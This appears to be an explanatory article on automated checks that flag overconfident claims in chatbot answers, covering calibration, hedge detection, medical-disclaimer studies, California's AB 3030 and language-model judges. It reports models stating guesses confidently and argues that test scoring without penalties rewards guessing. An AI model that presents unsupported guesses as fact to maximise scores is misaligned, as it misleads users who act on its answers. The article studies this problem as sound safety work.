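# Enforcing calibrated uncertainty language with automated output checks

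## What would an automated check on certainty enforce?

An automated output check, or validator, is a program that inspects an AI system's answer before the user sees it. It can pass the answer, change it, send it back to the system for another attempt, or block it. Companies that run chatbots already use validators to catch problems such as leaked personal data. A check on certainty would look for statements that sound more certain than they should, which are harder to identify. The problem arises mostly with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They learn to write from huge amounts of text, and they can state a guess as confidently as a textbook fact.

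An automated check on certainty is worth having only if it finds unjustified certainty without making too many mistakes, and if its changes help people make better decisions rather than just lengthening the answer with caveats they skip.

### One answer with three claims

Suppose an adult with a cold asks a chatbot for advice, and the model behind it generates this:

> Antibiotics won't cure your cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. You will be better by Friday. Honey may ease your cough.

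The first claim is stated without qualification, which is appropriate because it is settled medicine. The second is also unqualified, but nothing supports it. Most colds clear up within a week or two, though the time varies from person to person, and this user has not said when the symptoms began. The third contains a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a particular claim. The hedge, "may", suits the evidence on honey, which is encouraging but modest.

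The check sits between the model and the user. It splits the answer into claims, estimates how certain each one sounds and how certain it ought to sound, and then acts on the two estimates. It should leave the sentences about antibiotics and honey unchanged. Adding "probably" to the antibiotics sentence would do harm, because a user hoping for a prescription might take the word as a reason to ask for one.

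Changing the content of the sentence about Friday to "Most colds clear up within a week or two" is a better repair than inserting a hedge, because "You will probably be better by Friday" is still too strong if the cold started yesterday. The check could make the change itself or return the answer to the model with the sentence marked for revision. Blocking the whole answer would also remove two good claims, so it makes sense only where the bad claim could do serious damage, as a wrong dose could.

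The reason for the doubt matters too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that an ambiguous question and a gap in the model's knowledge call for different wording, but that a single confidence score cannot distinguish them. When a question is ambiguous, "It depends on when your symptoms started" is more useful than "I'm not sure" because it tells the user which detail is missing.

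A disclaimer would not solve the problem, because it is a general warning about the source or the whole answer, such as "I am not a doctor", and not about any particular claim. At the end of this answer, it would leave the prediction about Friday unchanged and cast as much doubt on the sentence about antibiotics as on the prediction.

### Sounding certain and being right

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to the claim being true, based only on the language of the response. "You will be better by Friday" might score 0.95 and "Honey may ease your cough" 0.55. Decisiveness doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a check has to compare it with something else, usually some measure of confidence. Such a measure can be good in two quite different ways.

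One property a check could enforce is calibration, which is agreement on average between confidence and accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. Calibration alone is not enough for users. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide whether to act on a particular answer, because every answer gets the same number.

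That system lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right claims from wrong ones. A second system might also get 60 out of 100 questions right, but assign 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated and no more accurate overall, but a user can tell from its scores which answers to rely on.

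Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The system that always reports 60% has an AUROC of 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The second system has an AUROC of about 0.88.

A check on the first system can only flag every answer or none. A check on the second can flag the 40 low-confidence answers, 34 of which are wrong. It would still flag 6 correct answers and miss 6 wrong ones that were given 90% confidence, even though the second system's confidence score is much better than guessing.

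Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. If a system reports 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones, a developer can rescale the scores so that 95% becomes very low. Rescaling cannot help a system that gives right and wrong answers the same score, because their rescaled scores would also be the same.

### Three standards for how certain a claim may sound

An automated check needs a stated standard to judge whether a claim sounds too certain. Warranted confidence is how certain the claim may sound under that standard, which could be the truth, the model's own confidence, or the evidence that somebody supplied.

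An automated check can only estimate whether a claim is true at the moment of delivery, so it can't directly enforce the obvious rule that only true claims may sound certain. If it already had the right answer, it could correct a false claim instead of hedging it. Truth does work well for grading the check afterwards, on questions with known answers.

The second standard is the model's own confidence. Yona and colleagues use intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. If the wording of each claim matches that figure, the answer shows what they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They argue that this goal is achievable, while eliminating errors may not be, because the words have to match something inside the system but the system doesn't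 have to separate truth from error.

The third standard is the evidence supplied with the question, such as a document the user pasted in or the results of a web search. A claim may sound only as certain as that evidence justifies. This is often the most practical standard because the check has the text to compare against. However, it does not apply to claims the text does not cover, and any mistakes in the text carry over into the check.

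The standards can conflict. Suppose a user pastes in the leaflet for a bottle of eye drops and asks how long the drops keep after opening. The correct answer is 28 days. The table shows how a check would treat an answer with no hedging in three versions of this case.

| What happens | Truth | Model's own confidence | Supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers "three months" every time; the leaflet gives 28 days | Flag | Pass | Flag |
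| The model answers "three months" every time; the leaflet has a misprint and also gives three months | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| The model gives a different answer each time and happens on "28 days"; the leaflet gives 28 days | Pass | Flag | Pass |

The first row is the troubling one for anyone who wants to rely on the model's own confidence, because the model is consistently and confidently wrong and its answer still passes the check. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge will fix them. That position is reasonable for people designing a model but harder to accept for someone building a check. The user with the eye drops cares about how long the drops keep, and the model's consistency matters to that user only as far as it predicts whether the answer is right. Experiments are needed to show how well it predicts this and what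 other measures of confidence a check could use.

No single standard seems right for every product. If a system answers from documents, they are the natural standard, but if it answers from what it learned in training, its own confidence may be the only one available. Developers should state which standard they use, because the same check can look reliable under one and poor under another.

### The rule

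With both quantities in place, the check comes down to one line. For each claim *A*, with decisiveness dec(*A*), warranted confidence *w*(*A*) and a margin *m* that the developer chooses:

flag *A* if dec(*A*) − *w*(*A*) > *m*

Unjustified certainty is decisiveness that exceeds warranted confidence by more than the margin. Here is the rule applied to the advice about the cold, with a margin of 0.2 and numbers invented for illustration:

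| Claim | Decisiveness | Warranted confidence | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics won't cure your cold | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.01 | Pass |
| You will be better by Friday | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Flag |
| Honey may ease your cough | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | Pass |

The check allows a margin because both numbers are estimates. If the margin is near zero, the check will flag claims because of measurement noise, but if it is very wide, the check will miss all but the largest differences. A developer might reasonably set a narrower margin for drug doses than for film trivia.

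The rule catches claims that sound too certain but not claims that sound too uncertain, so a model could pass the check by hedging everything. Suppose the model had hedged all three claims down to a decisiveness of 0.45, so that antibiotics "might not" cure the cold. All three would pass, even though the antibiotics sentence would sound far less certain than it should.

The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues use counts errors in both directions. It averages the absolute gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence across claims, then subtracts the result from 1. If the warranted figures in the table were the model's intrinsic confidence, the original answer would score 0.76 and the version that hedges everything would score 0.72. So the score penalizes blanket hedging, but it gives nearly the same mark to an answer with one wildly overconfident claim and an answer that hedges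 everything. An average like this is useful for comparing models, but a check has to examine each claim separately to find the sentence about Friday. A sensible design would probably also add a second limit for claims that sound too doubtful.

### Why anyone would want one

The wording of current models is a poor guide to their confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness score that weights every level of confidence equally. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

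Leading models also guess a lot. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. It was only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's next release did worse. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

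These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which means it gave wrong answers on about 5% of the whole test. Working backwards from Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) gives roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

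The benchmark is only indirect evidence about certainty, because it has no separate category for hedged wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones, so the older rates can't be compared directly with newer ones to measure progress.

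How people grade models may be part of the explanation. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

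OpenAI's stated policy already favors hedging. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The version dated October 27, 2025 lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). The instruction appears to have low priority, though. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, outlines an earlier version in which "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the lowest rank of authority in the document, while "Do not lie" and the instruction to avoid factual errors rank a level higher. Such a policy gives developers a goal for training, and an output check would test whether a particular answer meets it.

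## What can word lists and fixed rules detect?

The simplest way to estimate how certain a claim sounds is to look for particular words. A program that does this needs no language model and very little compute. It always gives the same result for the same text, and a developer can read the rules to see why it flagged a sentence.

### How a rule-based check works

The developer starts with a list of hedges, such as "may", "probably" and "I think", and a list of certainty words, such as "definitely", "always" and "guaranteed". The program splits the answer into sentences and searches each one for the listed terms, usually with regular expressions, search patterns that allow variations in wording. For example, the pattern `not (entirely |completely )?sure` matches "not sure", "not entirely sure" and "not completely sure".

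The program then has to deal with negation. "Not" can turn a certainty word into a hedge, as in "not always", and "no" can turn doubt into certainty, as in "no doubt". But the program shouldn't reverse the meaning of every listed word near a negative, because "Honey may not help" is as tentative as "Honey may help", and in "That can't possibly be strep throat", "possibly" makes the denial stronger.

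Programmers of medical software have worked for years on a related problem, detecting negation in medical records. *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish* describes NegEx as one of the most widely used rule-based algorithms for this task. NegEx looks for phrases such as "no evidence of" near the name of a condition. A later algorithm, ConText, also detects conditions that are hypothetical or in the patient's past.

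The last step is to find a hedge's scope, meaning the words it covers. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example had written, "Honey may ease your cough, and you will be better by Friday." The hedge covers only the claim about honey, but a check that looks for one hedge per sentence would also pass the unhedged prediction. Grammar helps identify the scope. "May" usually covers everything from that word to the end of its clause, while "possible" in "a possible infection" covers only the noun that follows. "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence usually covers the whole sentence.

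Once the program has matched each hedge to a claim, it can look up each claim's decisiveness score. A developer might assign 0.55 to a claim with "may", 0.75 to one with "probably" and 0.95 to one with no hedge.

### Plain statements

In the original answer about the cold, only the prediction about Friday is unjustifiably certain. A developer using only word lists could flag either claims that contain a certainty word or claims that lack a hedge. The table shows what each rule would flag.

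| Claim | Listed word found | Flag certainty words | Flag claims without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics won't cure your cold | None | Pass | Flag |
| You will be better by Friday | None | Pass | Flag |
| Honey may ease your cough | "may" | Pass | Pass |

The first rule misses the bad claim, and the second flags both it and the good claim about antibiotics. Neither rule can distinguish the claims because both are plain statements, with no words that mark certainty or doubt. The most common way to sound certain is to make a plain statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France," without adding "definitely."

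Adding "will" to the certainty words would catch the sentence about Friday. But "won't" is short for "will not", so a consistent rule would flag the antibiotics sentence too. It would also flag "The pharmacist will ask about your allergies" and miss "Expect to be better by Friday". A developer could keep adding exceptions, but each would address a particular wording rather than the reason the prediction is unjustified.

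Listed words can also mislead because they don't always express how certain a claim is. In "You may take two tablets", "may" gives permission. In "Definitely see a doctor if you have trouble breathing", "definitely" stresses good advice, and a rule that deleted or softened it could make the answer less safe.

Word lists are more useful as one part of a larger check. They can be used to score how decisive a claim sounds, and giving every unhedged claim a decisiveness of 0.95 is crude but often about right. Another part of the system has to determine how much confidence is warranted, because the wording of "You will be better by Friday" doesn't show whether there is evidence for it.

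### What hedge detection research measured

Researchers built hedge detectors long before chatbots became popular, mostly so that programs could collect facts from biomedical papers, such as which proteins interact, without treating guesses as findings. Those detectors looked for hedged statements to exclude, whereas a check on certainty looks for claims that should be hedged but aren't.

Early systems used handmade lists, and later ones learned from examples that people had labeled. One important collection of such examples is BioScope, which Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) describe in *The BioScope corpus*. It has more than 20,000 sentences in which linguists marked words that signal negation or speculation, along with the scope of each word. Two linguists worked independently, and a third settled their disagreements. According to *Negated bio-events*, the collection contains 11,871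 sentences from scientific abstracts, 6,383 from clinical reports and 2,670 from full papers.

BioScope supplied training data for the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition among 23 teams. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports the results. In one task, programs had to separate uncertain sentences from factual ones in biomedical papers and Wikipedia. In the other, they had to find the exact scope of each hedge in biomedical text.

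The organizers scored the programs with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). A perfect score is 100. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because only 790 of the 5,003 biomedical test sentences were uncertain, so a program that labeled every sentence factual would have been right 84% of the time.

| Task | Best F1 | Precision of that system | Recall of that system |
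|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biomedical papers | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 60.2 | 72.0 | 51.7 |
| Scope of each hedge, biomedical papers | 57.3 | 59.6 | 55.2 |

The winning system did well on biomedical text, finding about 693 of the 790 uncertain sentences and wrongly marking about 122 others. On Wikipedia, the best system missed nearly half of the 2,234 uncertain sentences. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biomedical sentences follow relatively simple patterns, while uncertain wording in Wikipedia is more diverse. Chatbots answer questions on many subjects and in many styles, so the Wikipedia score is probably a better guide to how well those systems would have worked on chatbot answers.

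A program got credit on the scope task only if it identified the exact hedge and both ends of its scope, so including one extra punctuation mark counted as an error. Many of those errors wouldn't matter to an output check, which only has to match each hedge to its claim. The two systems that used handwritten rules to find scope came third and fourth, with F1 scores of 55.3 and 55.2, only about two points behind the winner.

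Some hedges are hard to list because they are phrases whose individual words express no doubt. In one example from the competition's guidelines, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis," the phrase "raises the question of" is speculative, although neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative alone. Scope also matters here, because the thickening is a fact and only the cystitis (bladder inflammation) is in doubt.

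The Wikipedia task targeted what Wikipedia's editors call weasel words, which give an impression of substance without a source. These include "some people claim" and "probably", but also "clearly" and "obviously". The labels therefore group words that express doubt with words that express certainty. This suits editors looking for unsupported statements, but a check that learned from those labels would confuse doubt with certainty, which it has to separate.

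A program could not learn to recognize unjustified certainty from either set of labels. The organizers counted a sentence as factual if it contained none of the marked words, whether or not it was true or supported. By that standard, "You will be better by Friday" is factual, and a system with a perfect F1 score would not flag it.

### From hedges to the strength of a claim

Verbs can make a claim stronger without any certainty word. "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" describes a pattern, while "Coffee prevents strokes" is a causal claim. Yu, Li and Wang, in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (2019), trained a model to recognize such differences, using more than 3,000 sentences from the conclusions of medical papers. The model sorted sentences into four classes: no relationship, correlation, conditional causation (as in "may prevent") and direct causation. Its average F1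 across the classes was 88.

Yu and colleagues then applied this idea to exaggeration in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (2020). They compared papers on observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, with the press releases about them, and found that 22% of the releases turned a correlation into a causal claim.

This method is much closer to what an output check has to do, because it compares the strength of a statement with the strength of its source. A chatbot that summarizes medical papers could use it to check each summary against the original paper. However, the method covers only exaggerated claims about cause and effect. It doesn't cover a prediction such as "You will be better by Friday", which isn't a causal claim and has no source text to compare against.

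The 2019 classifier used BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. Older systems could use context too, but mostly through features their developers chose by hand. A model like BERT can learn from examples that "may" expresses permission in one sentence and doubt in another. With today's larger models, a developer can often describe the task in ordinary English instead of providing labeled examples, although a good description doesn't guarantee that the model's ratings will match those of human readers.

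Newer models remove many of the problems with unusual phrases, negation and scope. They don't remove the need for a standard of warranted confidence.

### Checking for a required phrase

Fixed rules work best for checking whether an answer contains a known phrase. Disclaimers are a good example because they tend to use stock wording, such as "I am not a doctor", and developers can require an exact sentence.

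Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, used regular expressions and manual review to look for disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions). They submitted every question and image three times to each model they tested for that task.

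They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count suggestions to see a doctor, because these don't mention the model's limits.

By this definition, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the 2022 group of models and 0.97% from the 2025 group. The years refer to the models; the researchers tested all of them between February and April 2025. The 2022 group contained only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its figure is a weak starting point for measuring the decline. The averages were 12.4% for the 2023 group and 7.5% for the 2024 group, so a real decline is likely even without the 2022 figure.

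Disclaimer rates also varied by topic and company. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a confident mistake could be dangerous. In the 2024 group, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included them in 57.2% of text answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

The published decline in disclaimers for images, from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, calls for more caution. Sharma and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of their figures for the four models is about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one than published.

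Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. For mammograms, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimer rates of 11.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and zero for the November version.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of answers about images when tested on low back pain. These studies used different tasks and prompts, and possibly different definitions of a disclaimer. A rule can count a given set of phrases very reliably, but the result depends on which phrases were chosen and how the model was prompted.

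### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

Excluding "see a doctor" makes a large difference. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) analyzed 908 answers from four models to 227 real patient questions. In 97% of them, the model advised the patient to consult a medical professional in at least some circumstances.

This doesn't contradict the decline that Sharma and colleagues found. Reis put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale, from no disclaimer, through a general disclaimer, to urgent referral. Each answer received the highest level it reached, so an answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "Go to the emergency department" counted only as an urgent referral. The 97% is therefore a rate of referrals, and the study can't show how many answers contained a disclaimer.

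The referrals varied with the patient's situation. A physician and a psychologist had rated 34% of the questions as low-urgency, but answers to those questions made up only 7% of the urgent referrals. Of the 160 answers to highly urgent questions, 156 contained an explicit or urgent referral. "See a doctor today" can therefore help a patient decide what to do in a way that a fixed disclaimer can't. But the patient can't tell from even a well-judged referral which claims in the answer are doubtful.

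A phrase search was not enough to place the answers on the scale, so Reis used GPT-4o as a judge model, meaning a language model that scores or labels another model's output. Two doctors rated a sample of 240 answers for comparison. Agreement between GPT-4o and the doctors ranged from 0.415 to 0.707, depending on which model had written the answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two doctors agreed with each other somewhat better, at 0.583 to 0.756, but still imperfectly, so distinguishing "see a doctor if it gets worse" from "see a doctor" evidently takes judgment even for people.

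A disclaimer doesn't necessarily mark the riskier answers either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between how often its answers to a case contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to settle whether disclaimers show where a model is likely to be wrong, but this result doesn't support using them that way.

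### A legal duty that a string match can meet

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters are exempt.

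The law also specifies where the disclaimer goes. In a letter or email, it must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or video, it must stay on display throughout. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

The disclaimer requirement is still in force. AB 1979, a related law the governor signed on September 30, 2026, describes it as existing law and doesn't amend it (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). The new law requires health care organizations to take reasonable steps so that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

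Software can enforce most of AB 3030 without interpreting the medical content. A clinic can add a fixed sentence and a telephone number to the top of every AI-written email, then search for that exact text (a string match) before the email goes out. This check will almost never make a mistake. A commentary on LexBlog points out that the law doesn't directly regulate the specific content of the messages.

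If a clinic emailed the answer about the cold with that sentence and telephone number at the top, the email would meet the requirement even if "You will be better by Friday" were left unchanged. If the clinic corrected the prediction but left out the disclaimer, the email would break the law unless a licensed provider had reviewed it.

The law doesn't require the disclaimer on messages that a professional has reviewed, so a patient can infer that an AI-written message with the disclaimer probably hasn't been reviewed. This is useful to know, but it isn't information about any particular claim in the message.

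## Can a language model judge how certain an answer sounds?

A string match can confirm that a disclaimer is present, but scoring how certain "You will be better by Friday" sounds takes a program that can interpret the whole sentence. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge.

### How the scoring works

The judge splits the answer into claims and scores the decisiveness of each. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reprints a prompt for this that Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva used in 2024 and that other researchers have since adapted. With this prompt, the judge extracts every assertion and estimates how likely each is to be true from the wording alone, paying special attention to hedges. The prompt includes four worked examples, all about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which a character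 becomes a profiler.

| Answer | Claim extracted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it is episode 2 | It is episode 2 | 0.8 |
| "Not really sure", but "I think" it "may be" episode 2 | It is episode 2 | 0.6 |
| It is either episode 1 or episode 2 | It is episode 1; it is episode 2 | 0.5 each |
| I don't know which episode you mean | None | 1.0 |

The third answer contains no hedge that a word list would catch, but a reader can't give both episodes more than an even chance.

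The extracted claims have lost their hedges, so the judge needs to see the original answer when it scores them. If one program shortened "Honey may ease your cough" to "Honey eases coughs" and a second program scored only the short version, the second would treat a hedged claim as a confident one.

A judge can also give a confident denial a low score. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that their judge gave sentences with "almost no chance" an average score of 0.03. That score is sensible for the claim that something will happen. But a check that flags only high scores would miss a chatbot's unsupported statement to a user that "There is almost no chance that you have strep throat." The check should extract the claim "You do not have strep throat" and score it at about 0.97.

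### Answers that dodge the question

The score of 1.0 for "I don't know" is a convention, and researchers disagree about it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) also gives the maximum score to answers that avoid the question. Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give refusals a zero. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that sets the score near 100 if the text firmly points out that there isn't enough information, but near 0 if it abstains, although many refusals do both.

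A score of 1.0 could lead an output check to treat "I don't know" as the most overconfident sentence in the answer and flag the model for admitting ignorance. It seems better to record that the sentence makes no claim and leave it unscored. When Liu and Cohan measure faithfulness, they similarly leave out answers in which the model declines to respond.

### How closely the scores match people's

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o to score how assertive a text is, using 800 texts that fourteen coders had rated from 0 to 10. The texts came from sources that included newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific findings. The researchers then asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of GPT-written explanations of why a political statement was true or false. The fine-tuned model's scores had a correlation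 of 0.55 with these people's ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The overall correlation depends partly on how the researchers made the explanations. They used GPT-4o to write a less assertive and a more assertive version of each one. The correlation was 0.04 among the less assertive versions, compared with 0.40 for the middle group and 0.35 for the most assertive. Correlations are usually lower when the texts vary less, but 0.04 is close to zero. The trained model could tell less assertive explanations from more assertive ones, but it could not rank the less assertive ones against each other.

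Tao and colleagues built a collection of shorter texts. Four language models answered factual questions at five levels of confidence, and crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these answers five times each. The researchers kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that were close to the average their most reliable workers gave for each level. The final test set has 1,622 answers with at least three remaining ratings. Filtering the ratings this way removes careless ones but probably some honest disagreement too, so the test set may be easier to score than ordinary text. Only 64 of its answers come from the high-confidence level, which is the most important level for a check for overconfidence.

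The table compares several judges with human ratings. The longer texts are those that Ghafouri and colleagues collected.

| Judge | Texts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Liu and Cohan) | Longer texts | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Liu and Cohan) | Longer texts | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gani and colleagues) | Longer texts | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gani and colleagues) | Short factual answers with an added hedge | 0.88 |
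| Three small models combined (Yeh and colleagues) | Hedged answers from Tao and colleagues | 0.85 |

Newer models were not clearly better judges. Of the eight models Liu and Cohan tried on the longer texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, ahead of GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Human coders also disagreed somewhat on these texts. A typical coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of all the coders, so the best model did nearly as well as one typical person.

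The results for short answers probably make the judges look somewhat better than they are. Gani and colleagues compared their judge's scores with a public survey in which people gave probabilities to phrases such as "about even" and "probably". The judge's prompt already included those two phrases in its worked examples, with scores of 0.506 and 0.689. Yeh and colleagues likewise gave their judges human ratings of hedges from Tao and colleagues' work, then tested the judges on ratings from the same work.

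Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. A judge that scored every claim 0.2 too high could correlate perfectly with people's scores, but the check would flag far too many claims because it subtracts warranted confidence from decisiveness. Gani and colleagues also report the average squared error. Its square root gives a typical error of about 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on longer texts, which is almost as large as the 0.2 margin in the example about the cold.

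A small specialized model may judge how certain an answer sounds better than a large general one. Tao and colleagues trained a compact language model on human ratings that they had kept out of their test set. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt and 17 for GPT-5 with the *Criminal Minds* prompt. The small model scored a whole benchmark in about a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes. However, the small model had an advantage because its training sentences came from the same source as the test sentences and had passed through the same filter.

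The convention for refusals may also have increased GPT-5's error. The test set contains 11 answers from the "completely uncertain" level, which human raters were supposed to score at 0. If GPT-5 followed its prompt and scored them all at 1.0, those answers would account for about a quarter of its total squared error.

### When readers disagree

All these tests compare a judge with the average reader, but readers can differ widely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which "possible" corresponded to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

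A plain statement doesn't always sound completely certain. In an example from Tao and colleagues, five people rated the sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" between 70 and 85, with an average of about 78. But under the prompt that Yeh and colleagues use, a sentence with no hedge should score near 100. The difference could change a check's decision. If the warranted confidence were 0.65 and the margin 0.2, a decisiveness of 0.78 would pass and one of 0.95 would not.

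Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the average is a poor target, because readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence. They suggest modeling the whole spread of readings instead.

Yeh and colleagues do this with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The average reading is α/(α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more closely. If the readers' scores have average μ and variance *v* (a measure of their spread), then usually:

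α + β = μ(1 − μ)/*v* − 1

Multiplying this sum by μ gives α, and the rest is β. Here are two phrases with the same average, using invented scores from five readers:

| | Readers' scores | Average | α | β | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase A | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.60 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 37.4 |
| Phrase B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Suppose the warranted confidence is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. Both phrases would pass if judged by their averages. But two of the five readers of phrase B would take the claim to be at least 80% certain, which is over the 70% limit, while no reader of phrase A would exceed it. A cautious developer could therefore flag a claim if more than a chosen share of readers would find it too certain.

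Yeh and colleagues estimate the spread from three small language models, each of which scores the text three times. The models' scores correlate with people's at 0.85, but this doesn't show that the models' scores differ on the same sentences that readers disagree about.

The method also handles extreme disagreement poorly. If five of the nine scores were 0 and the other four were 1, the formula would break down, and the researchers' fallback would produce a curve that peaks a little below 0.5, where none of the scores lie. Refusals could cause such a split, since some of the crowdworkers Tao and colleagues hired gave refusals 100 instead of 0.

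### Where the scores become less reliable

People often combine hedges, as in "I think it may possibly help," and the effect is hard to predict from the separate words. Liu and Cohan told models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more. For 13 of 16 common hedges, their judge's average score fell within the middle half of people's scores. This is good evidence only about single hedges. The collection by Tao and colleagues includes combinations, mixed in with simpler sentences.

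**Long answers.** The drop from 0.88 on short answers to 0.63 on longer texts may not be due to length alone, because the human raters had different tasks. Survey respondents gave probabilities for short phrases, while coders rated how strongly and confidently the longer texts presented their arguments, so an angry newspaper comment could score highly. Gani and colleagues put examples of both kinds of rating in one prompt. "Probably" gets 0.689 in a sentence about someone's birthplace, but a scientific sentence with "are likely to" gets only 0.267. Probability is the better choice for an output check, because the check compares decisiveness with a level of confidence.

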